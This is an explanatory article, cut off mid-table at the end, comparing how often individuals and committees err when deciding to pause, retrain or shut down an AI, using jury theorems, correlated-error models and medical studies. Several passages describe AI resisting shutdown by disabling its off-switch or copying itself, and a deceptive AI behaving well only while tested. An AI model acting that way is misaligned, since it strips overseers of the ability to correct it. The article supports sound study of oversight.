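# Error rates of committees and individuals in decisions to correct or shut down an AI

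## What is decided when people correct an AI, and what counts as an error?

A correction decision is a choice about whether to pause, restrict, roll back, retrain or shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The company that runs the system usually makes the choice, though a government can force it. Whoever decides rarely knows for certain whether the system is dangerous, so they may stop a harmless system or fail to stop one that goes on to do serious harm. An organisation can give the decision to one person or to a group, and it is not obvious which errs less. A group brings more judgments to the evidence, but its members may share a blind spot, and they usually take longer. Bribery, coercion and the capture of institutions can also corrupt a decision, but these problems are separate from honest error, which would remain even if everyone involved meant well.

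### Corrigible AI and its principal

A corrigible AI accepts correction and shutdown by the people entitled to order it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes an early definition by Soares and colleagues (2015), in which a corrigible AI at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs a broken shutdown button or reports the fault, and it stays correctable even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

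Designers have to aim for this property because it may not arise on its own. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the usual reason: an agent can achieve many different goals better if it keeps running, so a powerful agent may disable its off-switch or copy itself to other servers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) records that researchers have since reproduced such resistance in controlled tests.

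An AI's principal is the person or body whose corrections it should accept. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes an AI whose one overriding aim is to help "designated human principals" guide, correct and control it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes goals that allow changes through designated channels. Both approaches require someone to designate the principals or channels. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names the company, the businesses that build on Claude and the end users as principals. If they conflict over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, and an employee who bypasses those processes loses the claim to Claude's cooperation. In practice, the processes might consist of one executive or many people.

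*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. Anthropic allows Claude to object to an order and to refuse work it finds abhorrent, provided it does not use lies, sabotage or escape to avoid being stopped.

Suppose the engineering succeeds and the AI always stops on command. Its safety then rests on whether the right command arrives. This approach works, as Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out, only if people can judge well whether to shut the AI down and will also act on that judgment; they may be tempted to go on enjoying the benefits. Carey and Everitt make the dependence exact. They prove that an AI does no harm on average if three conditions hold:

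- it shuts down whenever the human asks (obedience);
- the human asks whenever, on the information available, letting it continue has a worse expected result than stopping it (vigilance);
- shutting it down does no harm on average (caution).

The second condition is about the human, although the AI must not undermine it by deceiving or threatening people. The condition doesn't count needless shutdowns as errors, so someone who orders a shutdown every time is perfectly vigilant. The proof still holds in that case, because it shows only that people end up no worse than neutral. A principal who wants some use from the AI needs a stricter standard that also counts needless shutdowns.

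This literature contains little about who the human overseer is. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same thing, but notes in a footnote that this assumption is false and raises difficult questions. Potham and Harms call for certified principals and review boards in high-stakes uses, but leave oversight by teams to later research.

### The available corrections

People can stop an AI in several ways. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for companies whose AI models are already in use, lists more than a dozen measures, from blocking one user to destroying the model. They fit roughly into five kinds of action.

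| Correction | What the deciders do | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspend the system, or one task it is doing | Restart it |
| Restrict | Bar some users, cap the amount of use, or remove features such as web access | Lift the restriction |
| Roll back | Return to an earlier version | Reinstate the newer version, if a copy exists |
| Retrain | Change the model's behaviour by further training | Reload a copy saved before the training |
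| Shut down | Withdraw the model from everyone, cut its power or delete it | Restart it if a copy exists; deletion is final |

A shutdown is technically reversible if the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that define the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Anthropic withdrew two models from all users on June 12, 2026, after a US government order, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they returned on July 1.

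The consequences for other people are harder to reverse. A full shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and *Deployment Corrections* warns that in some industries this could cost lives. The harm grows over time as more people come to rely on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people relied on either. A shutdown can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a release, so trained operators shut the process down in a fixed order.

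Mild corrections are easier to reverse, but they may leave the danger in place. For example, a rollback does not help if the earlier version has the same fault. In practice, people often have to choose which correction to make, but most of the mathematics and many of the experiments reduce this to a choice of whether to stop the AI.

### Four ways to get it wrong

A miss is leaving an AI alone when it should have been stopped or changed, and a false alarm is stopping or changing an AI that should have been left alone. Perez points out that both errors are possible even with a machine as simple as an escalator with a red stop button. Riders may fail to press the button when someone is in trouble, or press it for no reason and injure people on the steps.

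An overseer who becomes quicker to stop an AI will usually miss fewer dangerous systems but stop more safe ones, unless the overseer also gets better at telling them apart. The filters that screen requests to Anthropic's models involve the same trade-off. For the model Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened the range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks. The filter then refused more innocent requests and let fewer dangerous ones through.

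Two more failures do not fit neatly under either heading. First, a well-meant change can make the AI worse. Anthropic concedes that flawed training methods can unintentionally give a model mistaken beliefs or bad values, and retraining carries the same risk. Second, retraining can appear to fix a problem that remains. *Deployment Corrections* notes that one common method, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. In such a case, the deciders correctly saw a problem but chose a poor remedy.

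The other error is making the right decision too late. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. In Perez's account, the decision to stop the escalator was right but came after the harm. With AI, a delay can also make it impossible to stop the system. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, and much harder, perhaps impossible, once it has spread to personal computers. It therefore matters what the default action is if the deciders reach no decision in time. If the AI keeps running by default, a delay has the same effect as a vote to leave it alone.

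### The cost of being wrong

Counting errors is not enough to compare two deciders, because a miss and a false alarm can differ enormously in cost. The standard remedy is to compute an expected loss, the average cost of a decider's errors over many similar cases:

**Expected loss = p × m × C<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − p) × f × C<sub>false</sub>**

Here *p* is the probability that the AI is dangerous, *m* is the miss rate (how often the decider leaves a dangerous AI alone) and *f* is the false-alarm rate (how often the decider stops a safe one). The two *C* terms are the costs of one miss and one false alarm, in the same unit.

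In a simple example, an AI has a 5% chance of being dangerous, a false alarm (stopping a safe AI) causes a loss of 1 unit, and a miss (failing to stop a dangerous one) causes a loss of 50. A steady overseer who misses 20% of dangerous systems and stops 10% of safe ones has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.20 × 50 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.595. A nervous overseer who misses only 5% of dangerous systems but stops 40% of safe ones has an expected loss of 0.505. The nervous overseer does less damage, despite being wrong in more than a third of all cases, compared with about a tenth for the steady one. If a miss causes a loss of only 20 units, the steady overseer does less damage, with an expected loss of 0.295 compared with 0.43. Their expected losses are equal when a miss causes 38 times as much loss as a false alarm.

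Nobody can give trustworthy figures for the probability of an AI catastrophe or the harm it would do, so the formula cannot settle every comparison between a group and an individual. A group with both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate is better whatever those figures are. But if the group has a lower rate of one error and a higher rate of the other, the answer depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm each kind of error would do.

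The formula also simplifies by assuming two kinds of AI and one kind of correction. Stopping an AI after it has done the damage counts as a miss. Retraining that spoils a safe system is an unusually harmful false alarm, and retraining that leaves a dangerous system dangerous is a miss, even though it looks like a success.

### Why outcomes are poor evidence

A decision can be reasonable given the evidence and still end badly. Suppose the evidence indicates a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI is dangerous, and shutting it down would certainly hurt people who depend on it. Leaving it on may well be the better choice, but in one such case in a thousand it will cause harm. Carey and Everitt account for this by defining vigilance in terms of the information the human has at the time. In the terms above, the harmful case still counts as a miss because the AI was dangerous. Miss rates therefore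 measure how often deciders go wrong over many cases, but they don't show that any one decider was careless.

After a shutdown, people may never learn whether it was an error. If the AI was dangerous, the disaster did not happen, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Conitzer notes that an AI that people shut down out of caution might have turned out to be wonderful, though nobody could have been sure beforehand. A developer who has kept the weights can keep testing the model in isolation, and this sometimes helps. But *Deployment Corrections* raises the possibility that a deceptive AI would recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

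Records of past incidents have a related gap. Perez had two AI models classify reports of harm from a public database and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. That figure is not a miss rate, because in some of those incidents no stop was possible. The database also leaves out harmless systems that someone switched off unnecessarily, because it only collects reports of harm. Estimates of how often individuals and groups err therefore have to rely on mathematics and on experiments in which the experimenter knows the right answer.

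### Who decides, and by what rule

Five arrangements cover most of the ways people can make the decision. One person can decide alone. One person can decide after hearing advisers, though good advice helps only if the decider takes it. Members of a panel judge separately and then vote. Members of a committee discuss the matter before deciding, so they can learn from each other but also mislead each other. In a chain of approvals, a proposal to act passes from one person to the next, and any of them can reject it.

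Real organisations mix decisions by individuals, committees and software. In an imagined incident in *Deployment Corrections*, the manager of a company's security team takes a problem to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting, so a chain of individuals is followed by a committee. In another, software expels suspicious users before anyone meets to discuss them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems, but, as Perez observes, it does not specify who may order a suspension or on what evidence.

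A group that votes also needs a rule for turning votes into action. Under a k-of-n rule, the group acts if at least *k* of its *n* members vote to act. With five members, *k* = 3 is a simple majority, *k* = 5 is unanimity, and *k* = 1 lets any one member stop the AI. The effect of a rule depends on which action the votes are for. If all five must agree before the AI may keep running, any one member can stop it, as with *k* = 1, even though the rule requires unanimity to continue. A chain of approvals for a shutdown is as strict as unanimity, but the later people know the earlier ones said yes. The best value of *k* depends on how harmful each of the two errors is.

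To compare these arrangements, we assume that in all of them each member votes to stop a dangerous AI 80% of the time and a safe AI 10% of the time, like the steady overseer above. A member's competence, the probability of judging a case correctly, is then 80% on dangerous systems and 90% on safe ones. We chose these figures for easy arithmetic and did not measure them from any real overseer.

Even one such member's record is easy to misread, because the share of false alarms among the votes to stop depends partly on how many systems are dangerous. If 50 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, the member votes to stop 40 of them and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so about seven in ten votes to stop are false alarms. If 500 were dangerous, the same member with the same judgment would cast 450 votes to stop, and only 50 of them, or one in nine, would be false alarms.

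## When is a majority more accurate than one person?

Suppose five overseers like the one above judge an AI separately and act on the majority vote. Each alone would leave a dangerous AI running 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority leaves it running only about 6% of the time. The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind this result in 1785. The same theorem shows that if each member is wrong more than half the time, a majority is less reliable than one person.

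### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes an odd number of members whose errors are independent and who all have the same competence, meaning the probability of choosing correctly. If competence is above one half, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the right majority decision, and the probability that it does approaches one as the group grows. If competence is below one half, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to be wrong. At exactly one half, group size makes no difference.

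Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the formula for the probability that a majority is right. With *c* for competence and *n* for the number of members, it is:

**P = Σ C(n, j) × c<sup>j</sup> × (1 − c)<sup>n − j</sup>, summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to j = n**

Here *j* is the number of members who judge correctly, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. The formula adds the probabilities of every result in which more than half are right. For three members who each have a competence of 0.8, the probability that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

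| Competence of each member | One person | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 62.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares members' votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share that come up correct settles near the coin's bias. If that bias is 80%, a majority of a large committee's votes will almost certainly be correct.

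This explains why very large groups do well, but not why each enlargement helps. When two members join a panel of three, they change the result only if the three were split two to one and both newcomers side with the minority. With a competence of 0.8, they turn a wrong decision into a right one in 6.1% of cases and a right decision into a wrong one in 1.5%. The difference of 4.6 percentage points is the panel's gain in accuracy, from 89.6% to 94.2%. In general, the ratio of decisions the newcomers put right to decisions they spoil is *c* to 1 − *c*, which here is four to one. With a competence of 0.4, they spoil three decisions for every two they put right.

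When members are each only slightly better than chance, a majority vote needs a large group to be useful. If each member is right 55% of the time, even a panel of 101 would be right only about 84% of the time, roughly as often as a single good overseer.

### Competence on dangerous and on safe systems

An overseer may be better at recognising safe systems than dangerous ones, or the reverse. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. It requires competence to exceed one half in each situation separately. For example, a juror must be right more often than wrong about guilty defendants, and also about innocent ones.

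The steady overseer passes this test, correctly judging 80% of dangerous systems and 90% of safe ones. A majority of five such people misses 5.8% of the dangerous systems and stops 0.9% of the safe ones. Under the earlier assumptions, including a loss of 50 units for each miss and 5% of systems being dangerous, the expected loss falls from 0.595 for one person to 0.153 for the panel. The panel does better regardless of how much loss each kind of error causes, because both error rates fall.

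Members can have a good overall record and still fail this condition. Suppose each member recognises only 40% of dangerous systems but correctly leaves 95% of safe ones alone. If 5% of systems are dangerous, each member is right in about 92% of all cases, and a majority of five is right in 96.5%. But the panel misses 68% of the dangerous systems, where one member would miss 60%, so its expected loss is higher (1.71 compared with 1.55). The panel is more accurate overall because it makes fewer mistakes about safe systems, which make up most of the cases.

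Overseers could plausibly have low competence on dangerous systems if the danger is very specific. Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this problem, which the philosopher David Estlund raised, with the claim that someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast. Hardly anyone would believe the claim, even if it were true. Similarly, overseers might not believe that a model will sabotage one particular kind of task, because any such prediction seems unlikely beforehand. Dietrich and Spiekermann think Estlund overstated the problem, since it arises only when one option is far more specific than the other. A panel could partly avoid it by voting on whether the model is dangerous in any way.

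### Can overseers of an unfamiliar AI beat chance?

Dietrich and Spiekermann call systematic incompetence (being wrong more often than chance) unstable, because anyone who discovers it in themselves can reverse all their judgments and become usually right. But overseers of a new kind of AI may rarely learn whether they were right, so they could remain worse than a coin toss for a long time without knowing it.

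Overseers who beat chance on average may still not meet the theorem's two conditions, competence and independence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann argue are in tension. People who vote in secret and never talk can still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence or have the same training. An overheated room can also impair everyone's judgment at once. If the members of a panel overseeing an AI all read the same misleading test results, they will tend to be wrong together.

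One way to restore independence is to consider only cases in which all of these shared influences are the same. The remaining errors have personal causes, such as tiredness or an overlooked page, and it is reasonable to treat them as independent. But competence is then doubtful. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. An attentive juror will usually be wrong in cases like that one. Jurors may well be right in most trials, but that average covers trials with good and bad evidence, and their errors are no longer independent across such a mixture. Independence and competence are therefore each plausible, but almost never for the same set of cases.

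A deceptive AI that passed its safety tests would put overseers in the position of those jurors. The more carefully they studied the results, the more convinced they would be that the AI was safe. They would also not know that the results were misleading. In a 2016 draft of the chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people cannot tell whether the competence condition holds for a particular decision, because that depends on the fact they are trying to establish.

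They weaken the competence condition. Members may be bad at some cases, as long as each level of competence above 0.5 is at least as common as the level equally far below it. For example, a competence of 0.7 must occur at least as often as 0.3. Larger groups are still more reliable under this condition, but their accuracy cannot exceed the share of cases in which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share in which they favour neither answer.

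For example, suppose the evidence is sound in 90% of cases, where each member is right 87.5% of the time, and misleading in the other 10%, where each is right only 12.5% of the time. Each member is still right 80% of the time on average. But majorities of three, five and nine are now right 86.6%, 88.7% and 89.8% of the time, and no panel can exceed 90%. In the misleading cases, a majority of nine is right about once in 400 decisions, compared with once in eight for one person.

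The ceiling on a majority's accuracy could disappear if every new member brought new and independent evidence, as when several chemists each run their own experiment on a liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this is fully achievable, since a property of the liquid might spoil all the experiments. Still, the example suggests that a panel gains more from members who test an AI themselves than from extra readers of the same report.

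### When one member is better than the rest

Condorcet assumed equally competent members. Suppose that one member of a three-person panel is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best member alone, because the two weaker members sometimes outvote the best member when that member is right.

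The effect of unequal competence depends partly on the size of the group. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that the majority in a very large group is almost certain to be right as long as average competence stays above one half, even if some members are poor judges. In small groups the average can be misleading. In one of their examples, three members of a group of five have a competence of 0.8 and the other two are always wrong. The average is only 0.48, yet the majority is right 51.2% of the time.

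Feld and Grofman showed that adding a member who is better than the group's median member can also make a majority less accurate. In the panel of three above, the median competence is 0.6. If a fourth member with a competence of 0.65 joins, and a coin toss settles ties, the group's accuracy falls from 79.2% to about 77%, because the newcomer further dilutes the expert's vote.

A group can avoid this loss by giving better members more weight. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush studied people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's three departments. The best weight for each member is the logarithm of that person's odds of being right:

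**weight = ln(c / (1 − c))**

The group adds up the weights of the members on each side and chooses the option with the larger total. This rule is optimal if the members' errors are independent, the two options are equally likely to be correct before the vote, and both kinds of error are equally harmful.

The rule follows from how independent evidence combines. An expert with a competence of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being right, and a colleague with a competence of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. If the expert votes to stop an AI and two such colleagues vote to leave it alone, the colleagues' odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The expert's odds are 9, so the expert is four times as likely to be right as the two colleagues. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which gives weights of 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each colleague. The colleagues' combined weight is only 0.81, so the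 group should always follow the expert.

If the expert has a competence of 0.9, two equally competent colleagues should overrule the expert only if each has a competence above 0.75. At exactly 0.75, their combined odds of being right are 3 × 3 = 9, the same as the expert's. At 0.8, a simple majority of the three is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert alone. A larger group of less competent members could also outweigh the expert, but it would take six members with a competence of 0.6, all voting the same way.

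Weak members can still be useful if their votes count for less. Shapley and Grofman consider a group of five in which two members are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better members alone. The best rule is to let the two better members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they disagree, which gives the right answer 92.7% of the time.

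Small differences in ability can change which rule is best. For three members with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, Shapley and Grofman find that the best member should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule.

### Identifying the expert beforehand

All of this assumes the group knows who its expert is. In the panel with competences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a decider chosen at random would be right only 70% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the majority. To do better than the majority with a single decider, an organisation would have to pick the expert more than 64% of the time.

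The philosopher David Estlund opposes rule by the most competent citizens because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and the people excluded could rightly object. A company that chooses who may stop its AI does not owe every employee a vote, so it can accept less certainty about who is most competent if its choice reduces errors.

Few people have a record of decisions about shutting down powerful AIs, so organisations trying to identify the most accurate person might use seniority instead. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) found that general practitioners with more years in practice were no more accurate at diagnosing written cases. Confidence predicted accuracy on the written cases, but not when actors played the patients.

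A more confident person can even be more likely to be wrong. The British Psychological Society describes research by the psychologist Asher Koriat on pairs of people who answered the same questions. Taking the more confident person's answer worked well when most people knew the right answer, but following the less confident person worked better on misleading questions. For example, most people wrongly think that Bern is larger than Zurich, because Bern is the capital. Overseers would face the same kind of misleading question if an AI seemed safe for a bad reason.

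Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, propose a method that requires no answer key. Several people judge the same set of cases, and the organisation selects those who agree most often with the others. The method works because people who are usually right must often agree with each other, while people who are often wrong tend to be wrong in different ways. If two candidates' errors are independent of a third person's, the expected difference in how often they agree with that person is:

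**difference in agreement = difference in competence × (2q − 1)**

Here *q* is the third person's competence. If *q* is 0.8, a candidate who is 10 percentage points more accurate agrees with that person 6 points more often.

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether people who agreed more with others were also more accurate, using four sets of judgments with known correct answers. The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for 101 radiologists examining mammograms, 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, and 0.84 for both 90 political forecasters and 99 people guessing which of two cities was larger. Agreement on even a small number of cases was enough to select people who performed well above average on new ones.

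A company could therefore give its candidates practice cases long before an emergency. But if *q* is below one half, the formula turns negative and the method selects the worst judges. The method also gave no advantage on the cases that most people got wrong. If nearly everyone misunderstands a new AI in the same way, the candidates who agree most will be those who share the misunderstanding.

### Pooled diagnoses of cancer

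Like people deciding whether to correct an AI, doctors who look for cancer can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. The doctors' decisions are easier to study because later examinations usually reveal whether the patient had cancer. In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (2016), Kurvers and colleagues asked when a group of doctors is more accurate than its best member. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* summarises the study.

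The researchers took more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer that more than 140 doctors had made in earlier studies. They grouped the doctors on paper and applied two rules. One adopted the majority's diagnosis, and the other adopted the most confident doctor's. They then compared each group with its most accurate member.

The groups did better than their best member only if the doctors were similarly accurate. If their accuracy differed too much, pooling gave worse diagnoses than relying on the best doctor. This held across different group sizes and different levels of ability in the best doctor. It agrees with the arithmetic above, in which two colleagues help an expert with a competence of 0.9 only if their own competence is above 0.75. The study does not show how similar in accuracy the overseers of an AI would have to be, since doctors have seen cancer many times before.

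The best member is a demanding comparison, because the researchers could use the correct answers to identify the best doctor. An organisation without a record of correct answers will often have to compare a panel with an ordinary member, and the evidence for pooling is stronger in that comparison. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) reports that majorities of radiologists detected more cancers than single radiologists and recalled fewer healthy patients.

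Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found a similar advantage across a wide range of illnesses. They combined doctors' separate lists of possible diagnoses into one ranked list. According to Harvard's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy*, accuracy rose from 62.5% for individuals to 75.1% for pairs and 85.6% for groups of nine. Groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field. But a ranked list can include several answers, so these figures do not show how much a yes-or-no vote would improve accuracy.

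Pooling also makes the outcome depend less on who is on duty. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues measured how much deciders differed in sensitivity, the share of real cases they detect. When they replaced individuals with groups of five, this variation fell by 52% in breast cancer diagnosis, 54% in skin cancer diagnosis and 41% in fingerprint analysis. A company that appoints one overseer without knowing who is competent may choose someone who misses most dangerous systems, but on a panel of five that person would have only one vote.

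## What happens when the members make the same mistakes?

Voting improves accuracy because members who are right can outvote members who are wrong. This only works if members make mistakes on different cases. If five overseers all miss the same 20% of dangerous systems, the panel misses them too. Real panels usually fall between this extreme and full independence.

### Why overseers err together

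People who judge separately can make the same mistakes if they share evidence or training. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of economists advising a government in late 2007. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will fail to predict the coming recession.

The overseers of an AI may also share incentives. Company employees on a panel all have a reason to hope that the company's best-selling model is safe, and this hope can bias how even honest people interpret ambiguous evidence. Another employee added to the panel would probably share the same hope.

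Members can also copy someone they respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong in which each member copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. Suppose the leader, and each member when judging alone, is right 80% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a member who copies with probability *f* is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − *f*), which exceeds one half only if *f* is below 37.5%. A large panel whose members copy less often than this will nearly always outvote a mistaken leader. If they copy more often, the panel follows the leader and is right about 80% of the time, however large it grows.

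### Evidence that misleads everyone

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proved an early version of the ceiling on a majority's accuracy. If jurors usually read their shared evidence correctly, then as the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Voting corrects for jurors who misread the evidence, but not for faults in the evidence.

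Suppose a company's monitoring report is correct for 85% of systems, whether dangerous or safe, and each overseer reads it correctly 90% of the time. One overseer is then right 78% of the time, including the few cases where they misread an incorrect report and reach the right answer by luck. A majority of five overseers reading the same report is right 84.4% of the time, and no panel that shares the report can exceed 85%. A majority of three overseers with separate reports of the same quality would be right 87.6% of the time, as long as the faults in the reports were independent.

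Dietrich and List also prove that shared evidence limits how sure anyone can be after a vote, even a unanimous one. If 5% of systems are dangerous, a unanimous vote to stop by any number of people who read that monitoring report raises the probability of danger to 23% at most. Stopping may still be the better choice, and it clearly is if a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

### When a panel does worse than one member

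Ladha (1992) showed that even when members' errors are correlated, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, provided the average correlation between votes is low enough. For example, suppose a shared influence shifts every member's chance of being right between 0.7 and 0.9. The members' errors are correlated, but each member is always more likely to be right than wrong, so the majority of a very large group is almost always right. This no longer holds if the shared influence sometimes pushes that chance below one half.

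A panel whose members make the same mistakes can be less accurate than one of its members. Kaniovski and Zaigraev give an example with three jurors who are each right 55% of the time and whose votes have a correlation of 0.4. Their majority is right only 54.5% of the time. Adding two more such jurors lowers the figure to 52.0%.

A panel of three can differ from one randomly chosen member only when it splits two to one, so it is more accurate than that member only if most splits favour the right answer. In Kaniovski and Zaigraev's example, the panel splits in favour of the right answer in 21.5% of cases and the wrong one in 23.0%, so it does slightly worse than a single member. Because the members' votes are correlated, many votes that would otherwise have split are unanimous, and in those the extra members make no difference.

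The loss can be much larger. For example, the evidence about an AI might be clear in 40% of cases, where every overseer is right, and slightly misleading in the other 60%, where each is right 45% of the time. One overseer would then be right 67% of the time and a majority of five 64%. A very large panel would be right only about 40% of the time, because it would get nearly every misleading case wrong, while one person's judgment is noisy enough to be right by luck in many of them.

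### How many votes does a panel really have?

Statisticians convert a group of correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

**effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here *n* is the number of members and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if members always err on the same cases. With *r* = 0.4, five members have 1.9 effective votes, nine have 2.1 and a hundred have 2.5. The limit is 1/*r*, so no panel with that correlation can have more than 2.5 effective votes.

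In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to AI models that serve as judges. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes.

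The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried giving better judges more weight, but this recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even with access to the correct answers.

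A panel of judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on a system for labelling e-commerce data, reports an average error correlation of 0.36 among 21 AI judges. Their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt for a family already on the panel.

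Human panels may have more effective votes than these model panels. Kohli's figures imply that the errors of the people who labelled the sentences were less correlated than the models' errors on all three sets of questions. But those people's majority view also defined the correct answer, so the comparison is a weak guide to how overseers would differ on a hard case.

### The errors that remain in an unlimited group

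Effective votes measure how much the share of correct votes varies from case to case, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is wrong. To estimate the majority's error rate, Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each vote as the result of an underlying score. The score has one part that all members share and one part specific to each member. A member votes one way if the score is above a cutoff and the other way if it is below.

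The correlation between two members' underlying scores is *ρ*. As the group grows, the individual parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong whenever the shared part is bad enough. If competence *c* is above one half, the error rate of an unlimited majority is:

**error floor = Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(c) / √ρ)**

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a variable drawn from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) falls below *x*, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of Φ. If *c* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.5, then Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*c*) is 0.84, dividing that by √*ρ* gives 1.19, and Φ(−1.19) is about 12%.

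| Members who vote | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 14.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| No limit | 0% | 11.7% |

With *ρ* = 0.5, three members achieve almost half the improvement that an unlimited panel could. If *ρ* is 0.5 on both dangerous and safe systems, a majority vote by an unlimited panel of people like the steady overseer has an expected loss of 0.33, compared with 0.595 for one such person and 0.153 for a majority vote by five independent ones.

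Correlation also weakens rules that rely on one member to catch what the others overlook. If any one of five overseers can stop an AI, a dangerous AI keeps running only when all five miss the danger. This happens in 0.03% of dangerous cases if the overseers are independent, and in about 2.4% if *ρ* = 0.5.

The two correlations are easy to confuse. The *r* in the formula for effective votes is the correlation between members' votes, while *ρ* is the correlation between the scores behind those votes. A vote records only which side of the cutoff a score fell on, so *r* is usually smaller than *ρ*. For members with a competence of 0.8, a *ρ* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.29. Using 0.29 instead of 0.5 in the error-floor formula would give a floor of 6%, half the correct figure.

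### An experiment with 28 language models

Li and Hai tested their model with 174,384 votes. They used 20 models whose weights anyone can download, most of them small, and eight commercial models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Grok. Each model judged every item four times and answered only "approve" or "reject". The researchers knew the right answer to every item. They also compared panels of different sizes on a measure of loss that combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections:

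| Task | Items | Loss with 3 models | Loss with 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 400 claims with evidence for or against them | 0.245 | 0.194 |
| Mathematics | 400 worked solutions, half with a planted error | 0.895 | 0.921 |
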